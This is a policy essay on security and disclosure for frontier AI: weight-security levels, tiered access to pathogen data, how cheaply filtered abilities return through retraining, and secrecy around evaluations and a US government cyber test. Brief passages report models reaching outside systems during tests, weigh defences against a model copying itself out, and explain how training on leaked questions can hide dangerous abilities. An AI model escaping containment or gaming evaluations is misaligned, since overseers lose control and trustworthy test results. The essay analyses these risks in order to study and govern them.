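| Google | Full automation of any of its AI research teams | Level 4, if the whole field adopts it |
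| OpenAI | "High" | Safeguards before release |
| OpenAI | "Critical" | Safeguards during development as well |

Anthropic separates what it will do itself from what it thinks the whole industry should do. It says it can't commit to the industry-wide measures alone, because careful developers would fall behind if others kept weak protections. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* explains that the older policy committed the company to pausing if it couldn't put the required protections in place. The July 2026 version, which Anthropic (2026) still listed as current on December 2, does not unconditionally require SL4 when a model reaches a dangerous capability.

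The argument about competitors is reasonable for a pause, since rivals could use the time to catch up, but it is weaker for security. A company that protects its weights better than its rivals do spends more and works more slowly, but it also keeps rivals and everyone else from getting a copy of its best model.

Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) refers to RAND's scale most directly, although it adopts only the goals of each level and leaves the concrete measures open. Google also added its own Level 2+, which builds on SL2 with measures against insiders and well-resourced criminals, such as background checks and round-the-clock incident response. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a post by a GovAI staff member, calls this an improvement on the plain SL2 of earlier versions.

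Google gives its reasons for each level, which makes its recommendations easier to criticise. It recommends only level 2+ for a model that could help people with weapons of mass destruction, because it thinks those who would gain most from the help are unlikely to be able to steal the weights. But a criminal group could steal the weights and then sell them to others or publish them. For models that help with cyberattacks, Google accepts that well-resourced states might be interested, but argues that automated defence could limit the damage and that stronger security would hold back innovation too much.

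Google may also accept security below the recommended levels if it judges it adequate, for example because it matches the protection on comparable models elsewhere. If several developers followed this rule, each could cite the others' security to justify its own, and none would have to improve.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* ties safeguards to two capability thresholds, High and Critical. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, an outside analysis of the April 2025 version, reports that High capabilities trigger security controls, but that OpenAI had not yet specified its responses to Critical ones. In August 2026, OpenAI said it was rewriting the framework. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) reported that the company was also tightening permissions and network access in its research systems after an unreleased model reached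 outside systems during a test.

The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, which developers can sign to help show that they comply with the AI Act, defines security by the attackers it should stop, as RAND does, but sets no fixed level. It asks each signatory to state which attackers its security should stop, taking into account its models' current and expected capabilities. These must include insiders and non-state outsiders, which is roughly RAND's third class. The required measures cover unreleased weights, the interfaces to them, insider threats and testing of the defences. The Code exempts a model that is less capable than one whose weights are already public, which is sensible because a thief would gain little by stealing it.

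### Which levels the developers meet

None of the three companies' frameworks includes an independent rating on RAND's scale, so outsiders have to infer each company's level from its own statements.

Anthropic's ASL-3 protections seem to fall short of RAND's SL3, despite the similar name. SL3 is supposed to stop insiders, such as a senior member of the research team. But in May 2025, Anthropic excluded sophisticated insiders and insiders compromised by a state from the ASL-3 standard's scope, according to its log of policy changes (Anthropic, 2026). Some of the controls Anthropic planned in 2024 were still demanding, including approval by several people for any access to weights, and fake weights to catch intruders. The August 2026 edition of its risk report has a section on weight security, but the public version is redacted.

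Google's stated minimum is between SL2 and SL3, and the company says its actual security may often exceed the recommended levels. It tests its own infrastructure for weaknesses. The GovAI post nonetheless criticizes the framework for relying on internal judgement, since the framework doesn't specify when outside experts would take part or what they would see.

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026, is the company's public summary under the EU Code. It describes encrypted weights, approval by several people and restricted outgoing connections, but doesn't specify a RAND level or the class of outside attacker the company expects to stop. OpenAI also has ISO 27001 certification and SOC 2 Type II audits, which show that outside auditors have examined its security management and controls, but not whether a state intelligence service could get in.

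On this evidence, Anthropic and Google appear to aim for security between SL2 and SL3, and OpenAI's aim is unclear. Their actual security could be better or worse. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) found that protection varies across the industry and may not withstand sophisticated attackers. Some developers have made no public security commitments.

Security can still affect a company's decisions without a published security level. On November 30, 2026, Anthropic delayed its next frontier model by six weeks. CyberScoop's *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (2026) quotes its chief executive as saying the company could wait longer if he was not satisfied with progress by January. The delay is a real setback for the company, but the company alone decides what counts as enough progress.

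### Whether strong security would slow safety work

Strict security could most hinder the researchers who study a model for signs of danger, because they often need closer access to it than anyone else. Interpretability researchers, for example, need direct access to the weights to examine a model's internal workings. Under the draft SL5 standard, they would have to work inside an enclave, where interactive coding is forbidden. A researcher who now tries an idea, sees the result and tries another within minutes would have to wait for someone to test and sign each new program.

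Collaboration would suffer as well. If a safety team finds that a training method makes models deceptive, it needs to talk to the method's designers, who may be in another compartment. Publication reviews could delay a warning to other companies. An outside expert could enter the protected area only with a fully cleared escort, who would log everything the expert did.

Defenders of strong security can reply that most of this work doesn't require the weights to be easy to copy. The draft allows rapid experiments on the wider internal network, where AI systems can run code in confined environments without full human review. Staff could also approve a flexible set of interpretability tools in advance, so researchers could change the settings without a new signature each time. The analysis would run inside the enclave, and only a short summary would leave. Smaller models that don't need SL5 would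 remain available for early tests.

Weak security can also undo safety work, because a thief who gets the weights can strip out the safeguards. Thiergart and colleagues add that defences against state attackers overlap substantially with defences against a model that tries to copy itself out, though the current draft has no measures designed specifically for that danger.

The reply is mostly convincing for weights, because relatively few people need direct access and better tools could reduce the inconvenience. Interpretability is the hardest case, because researchers can't always predict which program they will need next. Developers should therefore build and test the approved tools before they turn on the strictest controls. Otherwise, the six-month switch to SL5 could interrupt safety research just when models become most dangerous.

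The reply is much weaker for insights, because no interface can replace a conversation between two researchers who don't yet know that their results are related. A developer could reduce the damage by placing only a few methods at ISL4 or ISL5 and by giving some safety staff access across compartments. But ISL5 forbids that access for the top compartments, so nobody at a company that adopts the rule as written could check how its most sensitive methods interact.

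## Sorting datasets by the capabilities they could add

A developer guards its weights and training methods mainly to stop other people from using them. Its reasons for guarding a dataset vary more. The data may describe private individuals, belong to somebody else, or have cost a great deal to collect. It may also teach a model to do something dangerous. Several of these reasons can apply to the same file, but each calls for a different restriction and a different gatekeeper. On the four-tier scale of Tarnbrook, the invented developer, they might work out like this:

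| Reason | Who could suffer | Who should control access | Likely tier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Privacy | People in the records | Those people, or a committee that represents them | 2, with analysis on a secure server and no copies |
| Copyright | Authors and publishers | Rights holders, or a court in a dispute | 1, with a searchable list of contents for rights holders |
| Commercial value | The company that collected the data | The company | 2, until rivals have something similar |
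| Dangerous capability | Potentially anyone | Experts independent of the developer | 0 to 3, depending on the capability |

Suppose a hospital wants to publish influenza sequences from its patients, with a note of how ill each patient became. Removing names and rare details may be enough to protect the patients, but a model could still learn which mutations make influenza more severe. The patients can agree to share their own records, but not on behalf of everyone the virus might infect. Jassi Pannu of Johns Hopkins University says in *Bioinfohazards*, a March 2026 interview on the podcast The Cognitive Revolution, that society protects individual patients' data much better than data that could lead to an outbreak.

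Copyright raises a different concern. Much of the text is already public, so secrecy does little for authors, who mostly need to find out whether a developer has used their work. In some cases, a community or a country decides who can access the data. The National Academies' *The Age of AI in the Life Sciences* (2025) quotes US guidance that repositories should be open, subject to privacy, "Tribal and national data sovereignty" and the protection of sensitive data.

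### The biosecurity data levels

*Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern* (Bloomfield, Berke and colleagues, February 2026) has the most detailed scheme for sorting data by dangerous capability. It assigns data to five biosecurity data levels (BDLs) according to what an AI model could learn from the data. A shorter version appeared in *Science* the same month.

| Level | What a model could learn | Access rule |
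|---|---|---|
| BDL-0 | Anything not listed below | Open, with optional monitoring |
| BDL-1 | General patterns in viruses that infect eukaryotes, such as animals and plants | Managed access, with logs and download limits |
| BDL-2 | How viruses that could cause animal pandemics change hosts, survive in the environment or escape detection | Accredited users with hardware keys |
| BDL-3 | What makes human viruses spread, cause severe disease, or resist immunity and treatment | Approval of the intended use, in a secure computing environment |
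| BDL-4 | What makes variants of potential pandemic viruses spread better, cause worse disease or evade immunity better than known natural strains | Screening in advance, with the closest monitoring |

The lowest restricted level mostly covers sequences and structures. The higher levels mainly cover functional data, which are laboratory measurements of how changes to a virus affect what it does. Producing functional data is expensive and takes expertise, so relatively few people would have to follow the strictest rules.

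The rules would apply only to new data, so virus sequences already in public repositories would stay there. Wei, Che and colleagues (2025), in *Best Practices for Biorisk Evaluations on Open-Weight Bio-Foundation Models*, collected more than ten million distinct sequences of human-infecting viruses from just one of these repositories.

Bloomfield and colleagues want Congress to create an independent Pathogen Data Board to write the classification rules, which would bind both private and government-funded laboratories. A lead researcher would choose the level before collecting any data. A committee would review that choice by a guaranteed deadline, and the researcher could appeal. This is better than leaving the decision to a funder or a developer, but it depends on the Board turning phrases like "reasonably anticipated" into lists of virus families, data types and quantities.

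When the podcast's host asked whether 99% of biological data would stay at BDL-0, Pannu, a co-author of the proposal, called that "a pretty good guess" but said she had no numbers to base it on. She thought BDL-3 and BDL-4 might affect a few dozen laboratories or fewer. As a rough check, *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues, 2026) found that proteins from human-infecting viruses made up 0.11% of the entries in a protein database. All viral proteins and their close relatives made up 4.8%, but that includes viruses of bacteria, which BDL-1 does not restrict. The 99% guess seems plausible for biology as a whole, but for a laboratory that studies how viruses evade immunity, most of the data it uses could be restricted.

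According to Bloomfield and colleagues, more than 100 researchers endorsed data controls in general, rather than the levels specifically. Axios' *AI's big biosecurity blind spot* (2026) reported that they had endorsed the framework itself.

### Whether leaving data out limits a model

Bloomfield and colleagues base their case largely on two biological models. The first, ESM3, designs proteins. Its developers trained one version with viral proteins and one without, and the version without them did noticeably worse on viral tasks. The second, Evo 2, reads and writes DNA. Its developers left viruses that infect eukaryotes out of the training data. Pannu, who worked on Evo 2, says its performance on those viruses was effectively random.

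Both results concern sequences, which are mostly at the lowest restricted level. The strictest levels are based on the further assumption that functional data adds the most dangerous abilities. Bloomfield and colleagues acknowledge that this needs testing and that several models already predict viral fitness from sequences alone. If larger models can predict function from sequence, the levels restrict the wrong data.

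In the most careful comparison so far, Maiwald and colleagues trained ESM-2 models, which learn patterns in protein sequences, at five sizes from 8 million to 3 billion parameters. At each size, they compared a model trained on the full dataset with models trained without viral proteins. One evaluation used the models to rank mutations by their effect on a protein and measured how well the rankings correlated with laboratory results, where 1 is a perfect match. At the largest size, leaving out viral proteins lowered the average correlation by 0.124 on viral tests and left it almost unchanged on 186 others. From the smallest size to the largest, the filtered models improved only 36% as much as the unfiltered models on viral proteins, but 99% as much on the rest.

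Most of the average loss came from retroviruses, the family that includes HIV, while the correlation for influenza's family fell by only 0.018. Maiwald and colleagues trained each model only once, so some of the differences between sizes could be due to chance. Even so, the influenza result suggests that a filter may not work equally well on every virus it covers.

### How easily the ability comes back

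Anyone who has a model's weights can continue its training on the missing data. Maiwald and colleagues restored their largest model's lost performance in 12 to 20 hours on one Nvidia H100 chip, for $47 to $79. The cost rose with model size, so it might become an obstacle for much larger models, but it isn't one at the sizes they tested.

Black, Hanke and colleagues (2025) found only partial recovery in *Open-weight genome language model safeguards*. They retrained Evo 2 on 110 genomes of human-infecting viruses, then tested whether it could predict which mutations would help the COVID-19 virus, which was absent from its training data, escape immunity. It scored 0.59, compared with 0.5 for guessing and 0.8 for a specialised tool. They did not test whether the retrained model could generate harmful sequences.

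Wei and colleagues tested how much of the missing data an attacker would need by retraining Evo 2 on a group of closely related viruses with one species held back. After less than an hour of chip time, the model predicted the held-back species as well as it predicted harmless DNA from its original training. When they held back a whole genus, the next grouping up, the model improved much less in one virus family and not significantly in another. Restricting data on one dangerous species therefore achieves little if data on its close relatives is open. This supports Bloomfield and colleagues' decision to define most of their levels by virus family.

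Wei and colleagues also trained a simple statistical probe on Evo 2's internal values, using functional measurements for 5,600 mutations. Without any retraining of Evo 2, the probe predicted mutation effects about as well as a model whose developers had not filtered out viruses. This supports restricting functional data, because the probe needed it, but it also means that a fairly small leak could matter.

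The results for language models look better, though the protection has limits. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained models with 6.9 billion parameters after removing documents that contained terms related to biological threats. The stricter filter removed 8 to 9% of documents. The models withstood 10,000 steps of retraining on about 300 million tokens, or word fragments, of relevant text, more than ten times what safeguards added after training could withstand. But Maiwald and colleagues estimate that a retraining run of that size costs about $50 if the attacker already has a suitable dataset. The filtered models could also answer questions about biological threats when given a passage containing the answer, so a model with a search tool may not need to have learned the material.

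Removing whole documents also wastes harmless text. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) removed only the sensitive tokens, which is like marking individual paragraphs of a secret report. They used medicine as a harmless substitute for a dangerous subject and trained models with up to 1.8 billion parameters. On medical text, their largest model did only as well as an unfiltered model trained with about one seven-thousandth of the computing power. When they removed whole documents instead, the figure was about one-thirtieth.

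A developer may want trusted customers to have an ability that it withholds from everyone else. Training a separate model for each group would be very expensive. Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, instead add small removable modules to one model and use the labels on the training data to steer each subject into its own module. The output of each modified layer is

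h_out = Σ mᵢ Eᵢ(h_in)

where h_in is the layer's input, Eᵢ is a module, and mᵢ is 1 if the module is on and 0 if it is off. The general module is always on. A vaccine laboratory could get the virology module as well, while the public gets a version without it.

They tested this with virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and the programming language Lisp, which stood in for a company's private code. The results closely matched those of separately filtered models, and producing five versions took about a fifth of the training compute. But their test of whether retraining could restore a removed subject used only about half a million tokens, so it is weak evidence of what a determined attacker could do. A developer would also have to guard the modules as closely as its weights, and could not include the dangerous ones in an open release.

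GovAI's *Coding Agents Are Changing the Biosecurity Risk Landscape* concludes that filtering slows or deters attackers but doesn't block them if the data is public and the model is open. That seems right, and it is the best argument for data levels because many biological models are already open. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (Chan, Karatzikos and Georgakopoulos-Soares, 2026) cites an analysis in which 61.5% of the biological AI tools classified as potentially dangerous were fully open source. It is much less clear how much harm the levels would prevent, because none of these experiments measured anyone's ability to make a pathogen, and Chan and colleagues find that hands-on laboratory skill is still a substantial barrier.

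### Controlled access in practice

Researchers already work with restricted health and genetic data, and their experience is mixed. At the US National Institutes of Health, staff committees decide who may use individual genetic data. Bloomfield and colleagues report that these committees can take months and that scientists have complained of arbitrary or obscure decisions. Appealing is difficult or impossible. During a delay of months, a biological AI project could choose different data or move to a country without the restriction.

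OpenSAFELY, a British platform that Pannu says covers the health records of 95% of the population, avoids some of the problem by never handing over the data. Researchers send in their code, and the platform runs it on the records and releases only checked results. Similar systems include the SAIL Databank in Britain and a US collection of COVID-19 records. Such systems make large numbers of sensitive records useful without letting them leave a secure server.

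Training an AI model on such a server is harder than running a statistical analysis. The server needs many AI chips, which small laboratories could not afford without public money. The finished model may also reveal its training data or retain the dangerous capability after it leaves the server, so Bloomfield and colleagues would forbid researchers to export the weights of models trained on the most hazardous data. *A Framework for Managed Access to Biological AI Tools* would separately restrict biological AI tools according to their risk. *Tiered Access for AIxBio Governance* (2026) compares that framework with the data levels.

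Bloomfield and colleagues give no refusal rates or breach records for any of these systems. Both matter, because a high refusal rate would support the complaints about arbitrary decisions, and a single stolen copy of a BDL-4 dataset could undo years of access control. The existing systems suggest that tiered access is workable for analysis, but they aren't good evidence that it would be quick or secure enough for training AI.

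The US government also has reasons to settle these questions. In late 2025 the White House announced the Genesis Mission, which Axios describes as an effort to speed up research by training AI on very large collections of scientific data. Labels matter more in such a project because pooled data can be more sensitive than its parts, and restrictions on the data have to carry over to the model. Common rules could also make research easier. Judd (2026), in *Securing the U.S. Bioeconomy*, complains that US biological data sits in separate, incompatible collections and proposes a single managed-access framework for human, crop, livestock and pathogen data.

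### Vaccines and outbreaks

Data that could help someone design a worse virus can also help design a vaccine against it. Black and colleagues accept that limiting a model's viral abilities may hold back vaccine design, especially in a pandemic. Bloomfield and colleagues reply that the vast majority of data would stay open, that legitimate researchers could still use the restricted data, and that governments should lift the restrictions for any pathogen causing a significant outbreak.

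The reply works well for research that doesn't involve human viruses. Gavi's *AI‑designed viruses are a test of whether biosecurity can keep pace* describes how researchers used Evo 2 and another model to design viruses that attack *E. coli*, which could lead to treatments for resistant infections. Evo 2 was able to help even though its developers had excluded all viruses that infect people, animals or plants from its training data.

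This sorting works less well at the start of an outbreak. *Would data access controls have slowed the COVID-19 response?* (2026) points out that early studies of how the virus entered cells and escaped antibodies might have been classified as BDL-3 or BDL-4. Researchers shared the first genome on January 10, 2020, and vaccine makers were choosing candidates before the World Health Organization declared a pandemic in March. An expert panel would have had to lift the restrictions before anyone knew how serious the virus was.

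Older data may be an even bigger problem. Pannu explains that vaccine designers knew to target the spike protein because of years of research on the earlier SARS virus. In a future outbreak, designers would first need functional data on the new virus's relatives, which an exception for the new virus might not cover. She also says that computational design was quick and that clinical trials, regulation and distribution took much longer. A few days' wait for data would therefore do less damage, but months in an NIH-style queue would still be a disaster.

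Governments could avoid most of this by deciding in advance. They could accredit vaccine and surveillance laboratories before an outbreak, and allow any new virus's genome to be published immediately. When a health agency reported an unexplained cluster of cases, those laboratories could automatically get access, inside the secure servers, to functional data on the virus and its relatives. If the outbreak proved minor, the panel could revoke that access, which it could not do if the data were already on the open internet.

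## Deciding what to withhold about evaluations

Filtering the training data doesn't guarantee that a model lacks a dangerous ability. The developer still has to test for it, and then decide how much of the test to publish. An evaluation has six main parts, and they call for different labels. On the scale of Tarnbrook, the invented developer, where tier 0 is public and tier 3 is open only to named people, they might come out like this:

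| Part | What disclosure risks | What secrecy costs | Likely tier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions and answers | Models train on them, and some are hazardous in themselves | Outsiders can't repeat the test or spot bad questions | 2, or 3 if they include working attacks |
| Method of drawing out the ability | Exact prompts and tools could guide misuse | Readers can't tell how hard the testers tried | 0 in outline, 2 in detail |
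| Pass mark | Developers may aim just below it | Nobody can challenge it | 0 |
| Raw outputs | They may contain usable instructions | Outsiders can't check the scoring | 2 or 3 |
| Score | Attackers learn which model is most useful | The public can't compare models | 0, once safeguards work |
| Conclusion | Very little | The public can't hold the developer to it | 0 |

Questions need protection partly because a model that has seen the answers in training can simply recall them. Suppose a model can really solve a fraction a of the problems in some field, and has memorised the answers to a fraction c of the test. Its score will be about

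S = c + (1 − c)a

If a is 0.4 and c is 0.25, the model scores 55%. If the danger threshold is 50%, the leak would cause a false alarm by pushing the score above it.

A leak can also hide a real danger. If a developer trains its model to refuse or fail the leaked questions, the score becomes (1 − c)a. A model with a true ability of 0.6 would then score 45% and fall below the line, although it could still help with similar tasks that aren't on the test. This can happen even if the developer doesn't intend to cheat, because its refusal training examples may resemble the test.

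Some evaluators therefore keep their questions private and publish the scores. SecureBio, which tested GPT-6.2 Astra, did this with its Virology Capabilities Test, a set of 322 questions about solving laboratory problems. In 2025, SecureBio reported that expert virologists averaged about 22% on questions in their own specialities, while OpenAI's o3 model scored about 44%. Readers could learn that a model had outscored the experts, but because they couldn't see the questions, they had to trust that the questions were good.

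A score means little without the method used to obtain it. A model that solves a problem on 10% of attempts has a 65% chance of solving it at least once in ten attempts (1 − 0.9^10). A developer can safely publish the number of attempts, the kinds of tools the model had and whether its safeguards were on. The exact prompt that got past a safeguard belongs in a restricted appendix.

### What system cards leave out

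Developers usually report their tests in a system card, a document that accompanies a new model. Anthropic's May 2025 card for Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 describes a trial in which people drafted plans for acquiring biological weapons. Those who used Opus 4 scored about 2.5 times as high as those with only the internet. The card omits the plans and the detailed grading scheme. Both omissions were reasonable, since a grading scheme for such a plan is partly a list of the steps.

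For cyberattacks, the card gave scores on sets of hacking challenges. But Anthropic's policy had no formal threshold for cyber abilities at the time, so readers couldn't tell what score would have been too high. A company that labels its whole evaluation "sensitive" can hide the lack of a threshold.

The nuclear tests were the most secret. The National Nuclear Security Administration, the US agency responsible for nuclear weapons, assessed the models and gave only high-level metrics and guidance to Anthropic, which published none of the results. In its December 2024 card for the o1 model, OpenAI described a nuclear test that used no classified information and warned that this limited what it could conclude about weapons development. A public nuclear test is likely to miss some of the most important steps, but the public gets little more from a classified test than an assurance that it took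 place.

Government testing of other abilities has not been much more open. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), earlier agreements gave NIST access to major new models from Anthropic and OpenAI but did not provide for public transparency about the tests. In June 2026 the government classified a test of cyber abilities from the start.

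### What Executive Order 14409 classifies

In April 2026, Anthropic announced that its Mythos model was unusually good at hacking. On June 2, President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, which gave officials 60 days to produce a test and a framework for using it. The Treasury Department shared the task with the National Security Agency (NSA), which runs US electronic spying, and CISA, the civilian cyber defence agency.

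The director of the NSA uses the test to decide which models count as "covered frontier models", after consulting the National Cyber Director, the president's science adviser and the head of CISA. Under the voluntary framework, a developer can ask whether its model is covered, give the government access for up to 30 days, and help officials choose the "trusted partners" who will get the model early to protect critical infrastructure.

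The 30-day period in the White House order comes before release to "other trusted partners", so the general public could wait considerably longer. News reports generally describe it simply as a period before release.

Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* reported that both the test and the threshold for covered models are classified. The order doesn't quite establish that the threshold is. It directs officials to "develop and maintain a classified benchmarking process" to assess cyber abilities "and determine the threshold" for the designation. Determining the threshold could be a separate task, to which "classified" doesn't apply, or it could be one of the purposes of the classified process, in which case officials would probably classify the threshold too.

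The order also allows officials to share "such assessments" with developers and researchers as appropriate. Axios applied this phrase to the threshold, but it more naturally refers to the assessments of models. *Memorandum of Points and Authorities in Support of Plaintiff’s Motion* (Florence, El-Mallawany and colleagues, 2026), a court filing that seeks publication of the framework, reads the order as classifying only the testing method. That reading fits the wording better, but it doesn't prove that the threshold is unclassified in practice. The government produces the threshold, so officials could classify it under the ordinary secrecy rules.

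### The unpublished framework

The order does not classify the framework or require officials to publish it. On August 3, a White House official told Axios that the framework had been finished by the deadline. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had commented on a draft. The official added that the government would not necessarily share information with everyone just because it was unclassified.

White House staff went through the framework with companies the next day. Forlini (2026), in *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework*, listed Meta, Nvidia, Microsoft, OpenAI, Anthropic and various smaller companies among those present. Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy*, added Google, but one of her sources said only a handful of companies were in the room when officials discussed the framework. The details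 would go only to companies taking part in the process, according to Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026).

Most of what the public knows about the contents comes from unnamed people briefed on that meeting, mainly through Axios' *Scoop* and Nolan's article:

| Reported content | What remains unclear |
|---|---|
| It covers closed models with state-of-the-art abilities and national security risks | What "state-of-the-art" and "national security risk" mean |
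| It excludes open models, and doesn't restrict them after release | Whether their developers may volunteer |
| Officials from several parts of the administration review each model | Who settles disagreements |
| Models stay in high-security environments with detailed access logs | What happens to the government's access afterwards |
| Employees have limited access during the review | How far a developer can keep using its own model |
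| Trusted partners get early access | Who qualifies, and whether foreign governments can |

If these accounts are right, the framework's definition differs from the order's. The order bases the designation on cyber abilities, but "national security risks" could also include biological weapons or military planning. A developer whose model falls below the NSA's cyber threshold might therefore not know whether the government expects to see it.

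The limit on employee access could be one of the more useful rules. Nolan points out that companies often use powerful models internally before anyone outside has reviewed them, and that an unreleased OpenAI model was involved in that summer's attack on the AI company Hugging Face. The limit would reduce that risk for up to 30 days. But companies were reportedly encouraged to submit models as close to release as possible, and by then their staff may have been using the model for months. Outsiders can't judge how much the rule would help unless they can see its wording.

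In October, Conner (2026) was still asking, in *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration’s New De Facto AI*, whether the framework prevents developers from sharing models with foreign governments. The answer would matter a lot to UK AISI, Britain's testing body.

### Open models and smaller developers

Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett (2026), in *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models*, also reported that the framework leaves out open models. MacCarthy (2026), in *US Government’s AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models*, attributes the exclusion partly to a campaign by Nvidia and the Little Tech Association. They had opposed possible restrictions on Chinese open models. MacCarthy finds the argument against banning such models reasonable, but thinks it led to an unjustified exemption from testing.

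MacCarthy's best example is Meta's Muse Spark. Version 1.1, a closed model, got into another company's systems during a test. Meta planned to release the weights of version 1.2, which would apparently put the newer model outside the framework. MacCarthy disagrees with the usual objection that testing an open model's safeguards is pointless because users can remove them. He says people can also strip safeguards from closed models, for example by fine-tuning them.

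A test of what the model can do with its safeguards removed is still informative, and for an open model it can prevent harm only if it happens before release. The government could take Fable 5 and Mythos 5 offline in June because Anthropic still controlled them, but nobody could have recalled published weights. The exemption makes much less sense for an American company that is already willing to submit its closed models than for Chinese developers, who have little reason to send their models to the NSA.

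Not all smaller and open-source developers are pleased to be exempt. Some people Nolan heard from thought the exemption would help companies catch up by leaving them with fewer obstacles. Others feared that customers would prefer closed models that seemed to have government approval. In *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*, Stan (2026) reported that officials had largely left open-source developers out of the preview, and that a coalition of left-wing and right-wing groups wanted the framework published.

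Early access is also valuable to companies that don't build frontier models. The Information's *Confusion Reigns Over White House’s AI Whitelist* described membership of the trusted partner programme as possibly "one of the hottest tickets in corporate America". A bank that gets a powerful hacking model a month early can find and fix flaws in its own systems before criminals have the same tool. Its competitors can't prepare an application if they don't know the criteria for membership.

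These complaints don't prove that officials have favoured anyone, and the critics have no way to find out whether they have. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, also by Conner, describes a hypothetical administration that secretly makes the Republican National Committee a trusted partner before an election but refuses the Democrats. Adam Thierer of R Street, a free-market think tank, also complained to Nolan's readers of a "de facto licensing regime".

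The order expressly rules out mandatory licensing, so "licensing" overstates the legal position. But in practice, a developer that says no has to consider what happened to Anthropic in June. Later that month, at the government's request, OpenAI limited the first release of GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners. The government approved a broad launch on July 8, according to a report that Conner cites, and the launch took place the next day. Rules with this much influence over a product's release need public scrutiny even if they aren't legally binding.

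### The lawsuit over the framework

On August 7, the Protect Democracy Project, a non-profit group, filed a Freedom of Information Act request for the framework, the names of the participants and the legal basis. It sued four government bodies on September 1. Tom Chavez, a start-up investor, supported the case in the *Declaration of Tom Chavez in Support of Plaintiff’s Motion* (2026). Arthur Rothrock, whose company Legion LegalTech had challenged the June directive, also supported it in the *Declaration of Arthur E. Rothrock in Support of Plaintiff’s Motion* (2026).

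The first release came within two weeks. Marcus (2026), in *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed*, found that its 132 pages were almost entirely blacked out. They revealed little except that Michael Kratsios, head of the White House science office, and Ethan Klein, the US chief technology officer, had taken part in the discussions.

The government and Protect Democracy then reached an agreement in September. On October 30, the Office of the National Cyber Director replied that it had found 30 relevant records, with 60 pages in total, and would release none of them. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reported the refusal, and Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026) summarised the accompanying index:

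| Withheld record | Length | Main grounds |
|---|---|---|
| "Voluntary AI Framework for Covered Models", dated July 31 | 7 pages | National security, a cyber information-sharing law, internal deliberation |
| Draft executive order, dated May 24 | 7 pages | Internal deliberation and legal advice |
| 28 messages telling AI companies which partners could have early access | 46 pages | National security, the same law, confidential business information |

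The index is the main thing the public has gained from the case since October. It gives the framework's title, date and length, and shows that the messages about trusted partners began on June 25, more than five weeks before the framework was finished. Officials were therefore approving partners before the rules were complete.

The national security exemption applies only to records that officials have properly classified. A classified framework is hard to reconcile with the August remark about "unclassified" things, or with showing the framework to company staff, who would have needed clearances to see it. Officials may have classified it afterwards, which Executive Order 13526 allows even after somebody requests a document, provided a senior official directs the decision. The companies may instead have seen a briefing or a version without the classified passages.

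In its letter, the government predicted "grave damage to national security" if the records became public. That phrase matches neither the order's test for Secret nor its test for Top Secret, so readers can't tell from it which level officials had in mind.

The government also maintained that it could not separate out any releasable part of the records. This seems implausible for the framework. A seven-page document about a voluntary programme very probably includes a paragraph on how to apply, which would help no attacker. Press leaks don't oblige the government to confirm anything, but they suggest that at least some of the contents are fairly harmless. As of November 6, Bot Mutiny had found no court ruling on the exemptions.

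### Keeping the test secret and publishing the rules

There are strong reasons to keep a cyber benchmark secret. A realistic test may include working attacks on software that people still use, and publishing those would immediately help criminals. The choice of targets could also show foreign intelligence services which weaknesses the NSA knows about. A developer that obtained the questions could train its model to fail them, as in the earlier example, and the government could then mistake a dangerous model for a safe one. If the benchmark leaked, writing a new set of realistic attacks would be slow and expensive.

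A secret test can still be a bad one, so the NSA should let cleared experts from outside the agency examine the questions and rerun a sample. It could also publish the number of tasks, how well human professionals did on them, and how much a model's score varies between runs, since none of this would help anyone train for the test.

The threshold is a harder case because the word can refer to two things. It can mean a description of the worrying ability, such as finding and exploiting unknown flaws in well-defended networks without human help, or the score on the secret test that counts as having that ability. The government should publish the description. Without it, Congress can't judge whether the line is in the right place, and independent evaluators can't build their own tests of the same ability. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026)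 argues that Americans shouldn't have to accept AI's high-stakes outputs on institutional faith, and the same principle applies to the government's tests.

The best argument for hiding the cutoff score is that a developer could aim just below it, but the largest developers can probably work it out. Suppose scores run from 0 to 100, officials tell a developer how its models scored, and each model falls in the middle of the remaining range. Every verdict of "covered" or "not covered" then halves the range, so five verdicts leave a band about three points wide (100/2⁵). Real models won't be so conveniently spaced, but a company that submits often will still learn much more than one that has never taken part. Secrecy would then mostly keep the cutoff from newcomers and the public.

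Publishing the score therefore seems better on balance, provided the questions stay secret. The NSA could discourage developers from aiming just below the line by using fresh questions to retest any model that scores within a few points of it.

The government has much less reason to withhold the evaluation procedure. Schools publish an exam's rules and pass mark but keep the questions secret, and the government could do the same. A company needs to know how to submit a model, who will see it, how long each stage can take and how to contest a designation. An attacker would gain almost nothing from knowing these rules. Florence and colleagues add that California legislators were considering AI standards without being able to see the federal framework.

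Some details deserve protection. A description of the building where the government keeps unreleased models could help a thief, and a list of trusted partners would show which other organisations have access to the models. The government says it derived the partner list from confidential customer lists, which is a reasonable ground for withholding some names. Confidentiality doesn't justify hiding the criteria for becoming a partner or the number of partners in each industry. Officials could publish those with the rest of the framework and put the names and security arrangements in a restricted annex.

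## Deciding when safety findings should be shared

A pass mark can stay public for years, but a safety finding may need a new sensitivity label within days, as SecureBio's result on GPT-6.2 Astra did once OpenAI had repaired the model. Other findings can keep the same label for longer, and some need little secrecy from the start.

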